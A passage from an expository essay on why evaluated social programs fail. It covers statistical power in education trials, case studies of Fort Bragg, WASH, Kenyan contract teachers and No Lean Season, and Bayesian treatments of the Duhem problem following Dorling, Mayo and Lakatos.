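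Comparing brochure parents with control parents who think equally well of science does not solve the problem. The control parents reached that opinion unaided, while some of the brochure parents needed persuading, so the two groups differ even though the trial was randomized. A crude questionnaire can cause the opposite error. It weakens the measured relationship between opinions and enrollment, which makes *b* too small and a true conceptual theory look false. The finding described earlier, that skill at refusing drugs did not predict drug use, is evidence about this second kind of link and carries the same risks.

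A separate experiment on the second link avoids some of this, if researchers can change the mediator without changing much else. Sims and colleagues recommend testing single links before paying for a full trial. They note that a set of laboratory experiments on how students understand mathematical proofs cost about £27,000, while an average trial costs the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a large funder of trials in English schools, roughly £500,000. They argue that a small experiment on handwriting speed could have saved the money spent on the full handwriting trial. A link's failure under good conditions is a strong warning, but a link that holds in a laboratory may still fail in a classroom, as the exercise in Hulleman and Cordray's study did.

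### The outcome and statistical power

Ruling out evaluation failure depends on statistical power, the probability that a study will find an effect of a given size if the effect is real. By convention, researchers aim for 80%. The smallest effect a trial can detect with that probability is about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. To detect an effect of 0.05, a trial therefore needs a standard error below about 0.018.

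Effects that small are plausible for many school programs. Jacob and colleagues use teacher training as an example. One study associated a one-standard-deviation improvement in teachers' mathematics instruction with a gain of about 0.10 standard deviations in their students' achievement. Most training programs improve teachers' practice or knowledge by 0.10 to 0.60. Multiplying the two gives an effect on students of only 0.01 to 0.06, even if everything works. The link between instruction and achievement is an association, so the true range could be higher or lower. Similarly, fourth and fifth graders typically gain at most 0.40 in a year, so a six-week summer program that taught as effectively as school would add about 0.05.

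Trials in schools need large samples to find such effects, partly because researchers often assign whole schools, and students in the same school tend to have similar scores. If each school has *n* students and scores within a school have a correlation of *r*, the sample is equivalent to only 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) as many unrelated students. With 50 students in each of 48 schools and a correlation of 0.1, a sample of 2,400 gives about as much precision as 400 unrelated students. Adjusting for earlier test scores recovers some of the lost precision.

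Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, analyzed 141 randomized trials that the EEF and NCEE had commissioned, with more than 1.2 million students in total. Both funders publish every result, so successful trials were not more likely to enter the sample. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, but the average 95% confidence interval was 0.30 wide, or about 0.15 on either side of the estimate. On average, a trial had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, and only nine trials had a chance of 80% or better.

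For each trial they also calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data would be if the program worked than if it had no effect. They assumed that a working program would have an effect between zero and roughly 0.4, with smaller effects more likely. A factor above 3 counted as evidence that the program worked, and one below 1/3 as evidence that it had no effect. By this standard, 23% of the trials favored an effect, 38% favored no effect, and 40% were uninformative.

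Lortie-Forgues and Inglis offered three explanations for the small and unclear effects. The research behind the programs may have been unreliable, the programs may have been poorly designed or implemented, or the programs may have worked but the trials were too weak to show it. The first is mostly theory failure, the second covers both bad plans and bad delivery, and the third is evaluation failure. They could not tell which explanation was right, and each calls for a different reform. One EEF trial, for example, paid pupils incentives to increase their motivation, but its primary outcome was national exam scores, not motivation.

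Camilla Nevill, then the EEF's head of evaluation, replied for the funder in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, pointing out that the paper had first put the share of uninformative trials at 57%, before a correction lowered it to 40%. She also argued that trials produce other useful information, about delivery, costs and mechanisms, and that a program that does no better than usual teaching may work just as well. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take more than 800 schools. Trials that large would leave money for fewer programs and often strain the organizations delivering them, so she preferred to test several versions of an approach at a smaller scale and combine the results.

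These are good reasons not to make every trial very large, but Nevill's conclusion that all EEF trials are informative under a better definition is too generous, because data on delivery cannot establish that an effect is missing, though they can help explain why it is. Nevill also wrote that the EEF's trials had been getting larger. Sims and colleagues, who include Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, have since extended the analysis to EEF trials published up to 2025 and found no appreciable improvement in precision.

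One suggestion is to use narrower outcome measures that match what a program teaches. Typical effects are about 0.17 on narrow tests and 0.10 on broad ones, so a study of the same size is more likely to detect an effect on a narrow test. The drawback is that a narrow test measures something closer to the mediator. Students may learn the vocabulary in a reading program without reading any better, so a funder who wants better readers still has to find out whether their reading improved.

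### Reading a null result

Jacob and colleagues call a result null only if the effect is small and precisely measured, so that even the ends of the confidence interval are too small to matter. An estimate of zero with an interval from −0.25 to 0.25 does not qualify, because the true effect could be a substantial benefit or substantial harm. By this definition, many results that people call null are only imprecise, and looking for the cause of failure in those cases is premature.

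For a result that does qualify, their framework starts with whether anyone should have expected a larger effect, what the program cost, and what earlier studies found. Cost matters because a school may count computer-based tutoring as a success even if it does no better than expensive small-group teaching. The evaluator then checks the study's methods, including its power, outcome measures and treatment contrast, then implementation, and finally the program theory. This order helps the evaluator avoid blaming the theory for a fault in the study or the delivery, but it can also bias the diagnosis toward implementation, since delivery is rarely flawless.

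The framework can leave more than one possible cause. Hill, Corey and Jacob, in *Dividing by Zero*, applied it to a training program for mathematics teachers that had null results. They had observations of the training, teacher surveys and logs, lesson videos, and interviews, but three explanations remained: district priorities and guidance that competed with the program, weaknesses in the program and its fit with teachers' needs, and the difficulty of the teaching it asked for. The first might be an implementation problem and the second a flaw in the plan, while the third could be either. A trial of the same training in districts whose guidance agreed with it would test the first explanation, but more interviews in the original districts probably would not.

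## What have trials of social programs shown about why they failed?

Most rigorous trials of social programs find weak effects or none. In trials commissioned by US government agencies, close to 90% of 90 education programs and about 75% of employment and training programs had weak or no positive effects, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website about program evaluation. These counts don't separate programs based on false theories from those that were poorly delivered or were no better than the services people already had. For a few programs, researchers collected enough data to argue about why they failed. One of the four below organized mental health care for soldiers' children, and the others provided latrines and clean water, extra teachers, and loans for bus fares.

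### Fort Bragg: better-organized care with no better results

In the early 1990s, a demonstration at Fort Bragg, a US Army post in North Carolina, offered the children of military families a "continuum of care", meaning a full range of mental health services, mostly in the community, coordinated by case managers. Staff assessed each child at intake. Critics of existing services had complained that many children got no treatment and that others got the wrong kind, such as a hospital stay when they could have lived at home. The theory was that children who received more suitable services would recover better.

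Leonard Bickman's team compared children treated at Fort Bragg with others who received traditional, more fragmented care elsewhere. The sample was 984 treated children aged 5 to 17. The team tested for differences after six months and after a year, both in the whole group and in subgroups that should have benefited if the theory was right, such as children with severe problems. They found only slightly more differences than chance would produce, and these favored the comparison group about as often as Fort Bragg. Children in both groups improved, but care at Fort Bragg cost more.

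Bickman, Summerfelt and Bryant examined intake assessment and case management in *The quality of services in a children's mental health managed care demonstration*, and concluded that staff had carried out both well enough to produce the effects the theory predicted. Implementation failure is therefore an unlikely explanation. The children received better-organized care, which was the mediator, but did no better, so the conceptual theory appears to have failed.

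It is less clear which belief was false. Coordination can only help if the treatments children receive work, and other researchers objected that little was known about the treatments used at Fort Bragg and that they saw no evidence these were effective. A case manager could do the job well and still place a child in a therapy that doesn't work. On this view, the study counts against the belief that organization alone improves outcomes, but the same organization might help if therapists used effective treatments.

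The comparison children also had access to a broad range of services, so the result may not apply in places where most children get nothing. The researchers did not assign children at random, and if Fort Bragg attracted children who were harder to treat, that could have hidden a benefit. A large hidden benefit is unlikely because so many comparisons showed no consistent advantage, but a small one remains possible.

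### Clean water, latrines and child growth

In many poor rural areas, a large share of children are stunted, or much too short for their age. One theory is that germs from feces stunt their growth. Young children swallow the germs in water and dirt or from unwashed hands, and the germs damage the lining of the gut (environmental enteric dysfunction), which slows growth. If the theory is right, water, sanitation and hygiene (WASH) programs should make children taller.

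Three large randomized trials tested this, and *The implications of three major new trials*, a consensus statement, compares them. They were WASH Benefits in Bangladesh, WASH Benefits in Kenya, and SHINE in Zimbabwe. All three enrolled pregnant women and followed their children for 18 to 24 months. In Bangladesh, according to *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea and child growth in rural Bangladesh*, the researchers enrolled 5,551 women in 720 clusters. They assigned each cluster to one of seven groups:

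- chlorinated drinking water
- better latrines
- handwashing with soap
- all three of these
- nutrition advice and food supplements
- all three plus nutrition
- no intervention

The three trials covered more than 18,000 children, and WASH did not improve growth in any of them. It reduced diarrhea only in Bangladesh.

Evaluation failure is an unlikely explanation. The companion paper on Kenya reports better growth only in the groups that received nutrition help, so the same measurements could detect a gain in growth. The trial was also large enough to find small effects.

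Poor adherence also does not fully explain the result. Families generally used what they received. In Kenya, they used the water treatment and handwashing stations less by the end of the second year, but children had not benefited in the first year either, when local promoters visited most actively and adherence was higher.

SHINE's researchers then checked whether the program had reduced infections, an earlier step in the causal chain. *Impact of Water Quality, Sanitation, Handwashing, and Nutritional Interventions on Enteric Infections* describes tests of children's stools for 29 pathogens at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months of age. Families in the WASH groups had received an improved pit latrine, handwashing stations, liquid soap, chlorine for their water and a clean play space. Their children had an average of 0.07 fewer parasites than children in the other groups, or roughly one fewer for every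 14 stool samples. WASH had no significant effect on bacteria or viruses, so the children were still picking up nearly as many infections.

People who favor the theory can therefore reply that the programs were too weak to test it. *Independent and combined effects of improved water, sanitation, and hygiene*, the main report on SHINE, offers two possible explanations. The hypothesis may be wrong, either because swallowing fewer germs does not heal the gut or because a healthier gut does not make children grow. Or it may be right, and the interventions were not effective enough. The researchers point out that children's growth improved in Europe after the industrial revolution and more recently in Latin America, gains that people partly credit to piped water, sewers and flush toilets. Some researchers now call for "transformative" WASH that would cut infection much further.

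The stool tests from Zimbabwe support this reply. They suggest that the action theory failed. Staff delivered the latrines, soap and chlorine as planned, but these did not keep germs out of children's mouths as expected. Because infections barely fell, the trial could not show whether fewer infections would help children grow.

The results from Bangladesh are harder for defenders of the theory to explain. Diarrhea fell there, which suggests that children swallowed fewer germs, yet they grew no taller. But caregivers reported the diarrhea, and they may have reported less of it because they knew what help they had received. Less diarrhea also does not prove that the gut had healed.

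The historical argument for transformative WASH is weak on its own, because families in those periods were also becoming richer and eating better. Its advocates should say in advance how far infections must fall before they expect growth to improve. Otherwise they can blame every failure on inadequate toilets. They could also give a few villages piped water and test the children's stools before anyone pays for another growth trial. Funders already have good reason not to buy this package of latrines, soap and chlorine to make children taller.

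### Contract teachers in Kenya

Contract teachers work on fixed terms, usually for much less than a civil servant's salary. Hiring one should make a school's classes smaller, and a teacher who can lose the job should work harder. Trials in western Kenya and in India had found that contract teachers raised test scores, and in 2009 the Kenyan government announced a national program.

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested the reform under two employers. They randomly assigned 192 government primary schools to three groups of 64, one to get a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, one to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, and one to get none. The contract terms were identical, and the program ran for 17 months from June 2010.

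| | Ministry | World Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that hired a teacher at some point | 88% | 86% |
| Average months with a teacher, out of 17 | 11.6 | 13.0 |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 85% | 96% |
| Average delay in pay | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| Teachers who felt that the union represented them | 38% | 15% |
| Effect on test scores, in standard deviations | 0.02 | 0.18 |

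The results in the last row depend heavily on an adjustment for each school's test scores before the program. Without it, the effects are 0.12 for the ministry and 0.15 for World Vision, and neither is clearly different from zero. The ministry's schools started with higher scores, so the same final score represented less progress. Bold and colleagues looked for tampering or faulty data, found neither, and attributed the imbalance to chance. Adjusting for it is reasonable, but the gap between the two employers is on the edge of statistical significance, and the evidence that they got different results is weaker than it looks in the table.

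If the gap is real, the extra teacher alone does not explain it. Average class size fell by only about 10%, which could be due to chance, and the drop was about the same under both employers. Schools seem to have moved some of their existing teachers to other grades. The trial therefore mostly tested whether contract teachers teach better, rather than whether smaller classes help. The ministry's recruits were no less qualified than the charity's, and none of the differences in their backgrounds predicted how much pupils improved.

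Bold and colleagues found stronger evidence of problems in how the ministry treated its teachers. Test scores rose less where teachers were paid late, and one extra month of delay could account for about a third of the gap.

Bold and colleagues also attribute roughly half of the gap to a political backlash. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the ministry may have expected similar treatment. Test score gains in the ministry's schools were 0.29 standard deviations lower where teachers had contact with the union, and 0.26 lower where one of the 18,000 worked in the same school. World Vision's schools showed no such pattern. The estimate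 is tentative because the trial did not assign union contact at random, and the information on teachers' views comes from interviews with 111 of them after the trial.

Late pay and missed visits are implementation failures, but the union's influence is harder to classify. The ministry issued the contracts as planned. The contracts were supposed to make teachers believe that their jobs depended on their performance, but teachers had less reason to believe this when the government was giving in to a strike. By Weiss's definition, that is a failure of the action theory, which assumed that a fixed-term contract would motivate teachers no matter who issued it.

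The trial also varied teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school's management committee was trained to supervise them. In the ministry's group, scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations in schools that combined higher pay, central hiring and a trained committee. With the same pay and hiring but no training, scores fell by an estimated 0.25, which could be due to chance. The national program most resembled the version without training. But each version had only four schools, so these figures justify little more than testing committee training again.

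Bold and colleagues' null result comes from the 64 ministry schools in their trial. They had no data on how the 18,000 teachers in the government's national reform performed. The Economist's *More is less* nevertheless describes the evaluation as finding that the reform had no effect.

### No Lean Season: a successful pilot that shrank

In northern Bangladesh, work and food run short every year in the weeks before the main harvest. Some poor families send a man to work elsewhere during these weeks. Others might do the same but cannot afford the bus fare, or cannot risk losing the money if he finds no job. The No Lean Season program offered such families an interest-free loan to cover the fare and a few days' costs. The loan was supposed to increase migration, the mediator, and the migrants' earnings would then feed their families.

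VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017) reports that in the first trial, in 2008, loans or grants of about $9 raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%. Household spending rose by 30 to 35%, and people ate 550 to 700 more calories a day. In a second trial, in 2014, the effects on migration were even larger in villages where most eligible households received offers. The nonprofit Evidence Action took up the program, and GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, made it a top charity.

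The results at scale were much worse. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues compare all four rounds in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (2023). The effects for 2017 and 2018 in the table are for the two districts where the pilots took place.

| Year | Households eligible for an offer | Rise in households sending a migrant | Eligible households that migrated with a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
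| 2008 | 1,292 | 18 to 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis | 42% |
| 2014 | 5,764 | 25 points with few offers per village, 40 with many | not given |
| 2017 | 158,014 | 4 points, not clearly above zero | 23% |
| 2018 | 143,721 | 12 points | 41% |

Delivery went wrong in 2017. The local organization that made the loans had planned for about 40,000 and had registered that number with the government. It then reached more villages than it expected and could not raise the limit. Only 62% of households that accepted a loan received one. Most loan officers had a target number of loans, and most hit it almost exactly. According to The Economist, many seem to have been expected to sign up 450 migrants each. An officer with a quota has an incentive to approach men who already migrate every year. IGC's *Lessons learned from a scale-up of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* also cites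 project administration as something that can limit a program's effect as it grows.

Evidence Action also blamed implementation. It stopped raising money for the program, changed the design and arranged another large trial for 2018. It dropped the loan targets and told officers to look for people who would not otherwise migrate. This time 99% of households that accepted a loan received it, and the number of loans rose to nearly 90,000.

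The repair may have helped, since the estimated effect rose from 4 points to 12, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be chance. Households in the loan villages were also more likely than those in the control villages to have migrated the year before (45% against 36%). Mitchell and colleagues adjust for this difference, but the adjustment may not remove all of its effect. Even 12 points is far below the 40 that the 2014 trial found where most households received offers.

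The loan records did not show this problem. By every measure the organization kept, delivery in 2018 was about as good as in 2008, and almost the same share of eligible households migrated with a loan. Only the comparison with control villages showed that most of these migrants would have gone anyway. If 41 of every 100 households migrated with a loan and the program increased the number migrating by 12, about 29 of the 41 did not need the loan, compared with about half in 2008.

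Mitchell and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to "delegation risk". Nobody can tell by looking which households will migrate only with a loan, so an overstretched loan officer who wants to look productive spends time on people who already plan to go. Only about half of the eligible households in loan villages remembered being offered a loan, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember an offer. From these answers, Mitchell and colleagues estimated that officers gave regular migrants who wanted a loan nearly twice as much attention as people who needed a loan to migrate.

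The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. People who planned to migrate would be more interested in a loan and so more likely to remember being offered one, even if officers had treated everyone alike. The estimate also assumes that the mix of regular migrants, people who need a loan and people who never go had not changed since 2008.

The evidence gave less support to several other explanations. Migration did not fall in villages without loans that were surrounded by villages with them, which is evidence against the idea that new migrants took jobs others would have found. Families had become better off since 2008, but when Mitchell and colleagues reweighted the 2008 results to match the 2018 population, the results still predicted an effect of about 22 points. The later years were also much wetter than 2008. Heavy rain seemed to make little difference, though rainfall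 overlapped too little between the years to be sure.

In 2018, the loans had no detectable effect in the six districts that had not been part of the pilots, and the reason is unclear. Households there looked much like those in the original two districts. Delegation risk does not obviously explain the result, because people in the new districts were just as likely to remember an offer. Lack of money for the fare may not have been what kept people at home there, in which case the action theory was true in some districts and false in others.

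Evidence Action ended the program in June 2019, before the 2018 trial was complete. *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* attributes the decision to the poor result in 2017 and to Evidence Action's break with the local organization, which followed allegations that the organization had tried to bribe an official to get the program approved. An investigation could not confirm any bribe, but it received limited cooperation. Finding a new partner and rebuilding the program might have taken one to two years, and Evidence Action thought it could do more good elsewhere. It said it was not claiming that migration subsidies do not work. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from the decision about whether the theory was right.

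### How secure are the diagnoses?

| Program | Well supported | Still disputed | Design feature that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bragg | Better-organized care did not noticeably improve children's outcomes | Whether it would have done so with more effective treatments | Separate checks on the quality of care |
| WASH Benefits and SHINE | Latrines, soap and chlorine did not improve growth | Whether a much larger cut in infections would | Nutrition groups for comparison, and stool tests |
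| Contract teachers | Little beyond a probable benefit under World Vision | How much worse the ministry did, and why | Random assignment of schools to employers |
| No Lean Season | Too few loans in 2017, and a much smaller effect than in 2014 | Why the effect stayed small in 2018 | Control villages in every round |

The Zimbabwe trial gives the most secure diagnosis of which link in the causal chain failed, because the researchers measured infections directly and had a randomized control group. The Kenyan teacher trial had the most direct design for separating the effect of an idea from the effect of the agency that carries it out. But it had only 64 schools per group, so small initial differences between the schools could distort the main comparison.

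Delivery data were least useful on their own. The ministry and World Vision hired teachers at almost the same rate, and the loan records in Bangladesh looked as good in 2018 as in the pilot. The problems concerned what teachers expected to happen to their jobs and which families would have migrated without help, and the routine records covered neither. An evaluator with only those records would have found no implementation failure and might have blamed the theory for a fault in how staff or officials behaved.

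These programs also fit the pattern that Birckmayer and Weiss found in their review of six theory-based evaluations, none of which left the original theory completely intact. They warned that evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to the theory. They also noted how hard it is to scale up a successful pilot, nearly two decades before No Lean Season had the same difficulty.

In *Remittance Frictions and Seasonal Poverty*, Mobarak, Vernot and Kharel (2026) conclude that migration relieves seasonal hunger only if families can use the earnings in time. This adds a condition to the part of the migration theory that had looked safest. They studied a region of Nepal where 79% of households already send someone away to work. Many of the migrants go to India and carry their earnings home by hand at harvest, after the hungry weeks have passed. In a randomized trial, the researchers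 offered families at home an interest-free loan of about $90 during the lean season, to repay when the migrant returned. Families who received the offer had more secure food supplies and harvested more rice, although the migrants earned no more than before, and 98% of borrowers repaid. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion is an inference from the effects of a loan, since they did not test an easier way of sending money home.

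## How much should a failure lower belief in the theory?

A failure should lower belief in a theory only to the extent that the failure is less likely if the theory is true than if it is false. If staff often deliver such programs badly, or studies often miss their effects, even programs based on a true theory will often have disappointing results, so one such result is weak evidence against the theory. Given starting estimates, evaluators can use probability theory to calculate how much their belief should fall.

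### The Duhem problem

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They also rely on auxiliary assumptions, which are anything besides the theory that must be true for the test to come out as predicted. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this "holist underdetermination."

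In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem discusses Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Newton's system implied that light travels faster in water than in air. François Arago proposed comparing the two speeds to refute the projectile theory, and Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem argues that the result refuted only the system as a whole, which also contained assumptions about how water and air act on the projectiles. Physicists who cared enough about the projectiles could have kept them and changed those assumptions.

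Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Evaluators are somewhere in between. They can examine some parts of a program separately, by watching the sessions and measuring the mediator, but they cannot observe what the same program would have achieved that year with better staff.

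### Dorling's calculation

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by a rule, Bayes' theorem. One form of it uses odds, the probability that a theory is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the theory is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this to an episode in astronomy. Astronomers knew that the moon seemed to be gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and instead gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

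Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption an independent 0.6. If both were true, the observed motion could not occur. If the auxiliary assumption was false, the motion had some probability *p*, whether or not Newton was right. If the auxiliary assumption was true and Newton was wrong, the probability was only *p*/50, because hardly any rival theory would make the moon speed up by the right amount. The steps are then:

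- probability of the result if Newton's theory is true: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × *p* = 0.4*p*
- probability of the result if it is false: 0.6 × *p*/50 + 0.4 × *p* = 0.412*p*
- new odds on Newton's theory: 9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.412 = 8.74, a probability of 0.897

Belief in Newton's theory barely moves. The same method takes belief in the auxiliary assumption from 0.6 to 0.003.

Newton's theory lost little probability mainly because nearly all its rivals also failed to explain the moon's motion, not because of its higher starting probability. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, repeated the calculation with starting probabilities of 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary assumption. The theory fell only to 0.56, while the auxiliary assumption fell to 0.067.

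Dorling thought that theories in the social sciences rarely have this protection, because some plausible rival usually predicts the result that counts against them. Marx expected workers' living standards to fall under capitalism, and when they rose, almost any other theory could explain the rise. The theories behind most social programs are in the same position, because the obvious rival is that the program does nothing, which predicts a null result.

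### A disappointing program

Suppose a program's theory has a 0.5 chance of being right and staff have an independent 0.6 chance of implementing it well. The study shows success with probability 0.8 if the theory is right and implementation is good, and never otherwise.

| Theory | Implementation | Chance beforehand | Chance that the study shows failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
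| Right | Poor | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | Good | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | Poor | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.76, the overall chance of failure. After a failure, belief in the theory is the share of that total in which the theory is right, counting only the rows that fit what the evaluator knows about implementation:

- implementation unknown: (0.06 + 0.20) ÷ 0.76 = 0.34
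- implementation known to be good: 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.30) = 0.17
- program never delivered: 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.50

The last figure illustrates the Type III error. A study of a program that nobody delivered would show failure whether the theory was right or wrong, so belief in the theory does not change. When the quality of implementation is unknown, failure lowers belief in the theory from 0.5 to 0.34 and belief in good implementation from 0.6 to 0.47, which is (0.06 + 0.30) ÷ 0.76.

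The 0.17 that remains after good implementation is the chance of an evaluation failure, which depends on the study's power. In the large education trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis analyzed, the average chance of detecting a typical effect was only 23%. If power is 0.23 instead of 0.8, belief in the theory is still 0.44 after a well-implemented program fails. False positives matter much less. If a worthless or undelivered program had a 5% chance of appearing to succeed, none of the three results would change by more than about 0.01.

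Dorling analyzed a physics experiment with the same structure. Richard Holt looked for certain correlations that quantum theory predicted and its local "hidden variable" rivals ruled out, and did not find them. Dorling supposed that Holt had initially given quantum theory a probability of 0.45 and his apparatus a 0.8 chance of being sensitive enough to detect the correlations. An insensitive apparatus would find none whether or not quantum theory was true. Given these figures, Holt's result lowered the probability of quantum theory to 0.14 and the probability that the apparatus was sensitive enough to 0.69. Holt did not publish, and John Clauser then found the correlations with a slightly different apparatus. Even a tentative result like Clauser's would have raised the probability of quantum theory to 0.89. These probabilities rest on Dorling's guesses about Holt's beliefs, but the case shows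 that a theory can recover from 0.14 when someone tests it with other equipment.

### Where the numbers come from

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, argued that calculations like Dorling's do not solve Duhem's problem. Swapping the theory and the auxiliary assumption throughout the calculation, in both the starting probabilities and the probabilities of the result, reverses the verdict, and Bayes's theorem cannot settle which set of numbers is justified. She also thought the figure of 0.003 expressed far too much confidence. Astronomers had only weak evidence that tidal friction was negligible, which was a reason not to blame Newton's theory, but they did not yet have positive evidence that friction was the cause.

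Mayo proposes instead to test the auxiliary assumption separately. During the solar eclipse of 1919, one telescope gave results that conflicted with Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight. Arthur Eddington argued that heat had distorted its mirror. Opponents were more suspicious because Eddington was known to favor Einstein. In Mayo's account, an analysis of the data settled the dispute. Dorling held instead that there was no direct evidence of distortion at the time, and that physicists reasonably blamed the larger mirror because it was more likely to warp.

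Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, noted that implementation failure is hard to identify unless somebody has delivered the program correctly somewhere. He gave the example of payments to newly released prisoners. Re-arrests fell by 8 percent when researchers ran the program in Baltimore. The benefit disappeared when state employment agencies ran it in Texas and Georgia, because they paid people only while they were unemployed, which discouraged them from working. Without the Baltimore trial, the later results would have looked like evidence that money does not keep people out of jail.

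Mayo is right that we cannot learn what happened at a site from arithmetic. But a funder often has to act before anyone finds out, and the calculation shows how much the missing information would matter. In the worked case, learning whether staff delivered the program moves belief in the theory from 0.34 to either 0.17 or 0.50.

### When theory and implementation are linked

The worked case assumes that a program is equally likely to be delivered well whether its theory is right or wrong. In practice, a program with a correct theory may be delivered better, because participants keep coming to sessions that help them and staff work harder at something they can see succeeding. It can also be delivered worse, if correct theories tend to require something difficult, such as weekly visits from a nurse.

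The table keeps the 0.5 chance that the theory is right and the overall 0.6 chance of good implementation, but links them.

| Chance of good implementation | Belief after a failure, implementation unknown | Implementation good | Never delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 either way | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 if the theory is right, 0.4 if wrong | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 if the theory is right, 0.8 if wrong | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

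In the second row, finding out how well staff delivered the program makes almost no difference, because poor delivery is now a symptom of a bad theory and no longer excuses it. In the third row, poor delivery is evidence for the theory, and belief rises to 0.75 even though the study found no effect. Anyone who wants to excuse a theory because staff delivered the program badly therefore needs a reason to think that a wrong theory would not have caused the bad delivery. A flood that closed the center is such a reason, but staff losing interest after a month may not be.

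### Repeated failures and repeated excuses

If a program fails several times, with implementation unknown and independent each time, belief in the theory falls quickly, because each failure multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.52 (the chance that a program with a right theory fails). But if one agency runs every site the same way, implementation is not independent across sites. If that agency is incompetent, every site fails even if the theory is right.

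Suppose the program's managers blame poor execution after every failure. If an evaluator has confirmed the poor execution each time, none of the failures counts against the theory. If the managers would have blamed execution however good it was, the odds on the theory fall as much as they would have without the excuse. The odds fall by a smaller amount if managers always blame execution when it was poor and half the time when it was good.

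| Failures | Implementation unknown, independent each time | One agency runs every site | Excuse each time, false half the time that execution was good | Poor execution confirmed each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The second column of results never falls below about 0.29, no matter how many sites fail. If the community development corporations described earlier all shared a fault, a hundred failures would be barely more informative than three.

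Attributing each failure to confirmed poor delivery leaves belief in the causal claim unchanged, as the last column shows, but repeated poor delivery is evidence that staff may be unable to deliver the program. If staff had a 0.6 chance of delivering it well each time, the chance of five poor deliveries in a row would be 0.4^5, or about 1%. Suppose we had initially given a 10% chance that ordinary staff could never deliver the program. After three confirmed poor deliveries, that chance would be 63%, and after five it would be 92%. Belief in the causal claim would still be 0.5, but the chance that the next study shows success would have fallen from about 22% to 2%.

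Five confirmed implementation failures can be a very good reason to doubt the program without lowering belief in its theory. The program's supporters can respond by showing one site where staff did deliver it, which is the evidence Rossi thought necessary.

### A low starting point

A starting probability of 0.5 is generous for most social programs. Under the 1987 version of Rossi's Iron Law, the best advance estimate of a large program's net impact is zero. In the US education trials mentioned earlier, only about one program in ten had more than a weak effect. A starting probability of 0.2 would roughly match that record if the chance of good implementation is 0.6 and the study's chance of detecting an effect is 0.8 (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096). A failure would then lower belief in the theory from 0.2 to 0.12 if the quality of implementation is unknown, or to 0.05 if implementation is known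 to have been good.

But poor implementation could also explain the same record. If theories are right half the time and staff implement them well only 24% of the time, the probability of success is again 0.096, and a failure lowers belief in the theory only from 0.50 to 0.45 when we don't know how well it was implemented. A long list of null results is a good reason to expect another one, but it doesn't show whether bad ideas or bad delivery produced the list, and the two explanations lead to very different conclusions about the next failure.

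Which programs are on the list also matters. Rossi thought that programs meant to change individuals fail more often than others. He also observed that nobody had rigorously evaluated US old-age pensions, because everyone could see that they raise the incomes of the retired. A record drawn only from evaluated programs therefore leaves out some of the surest successes. Such a record would be too pessimistic for judging a plan to mail checks, though it is probably about right for a plan to reform prisoners through counseling.

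### Lakatos's test and Feyerabend's objection

Hartmann (2024) doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science who had his own answer to Duhem's problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, Lakatos judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than one theory at a time. The theories in a series share a "hard core" of central claims. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the auxiliary assumptions around it. Lakatos thought they were entitled to do so, but he called a programme progressive only if each new version predicts something that neither earlier versions nor rivals predicted, and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if not.

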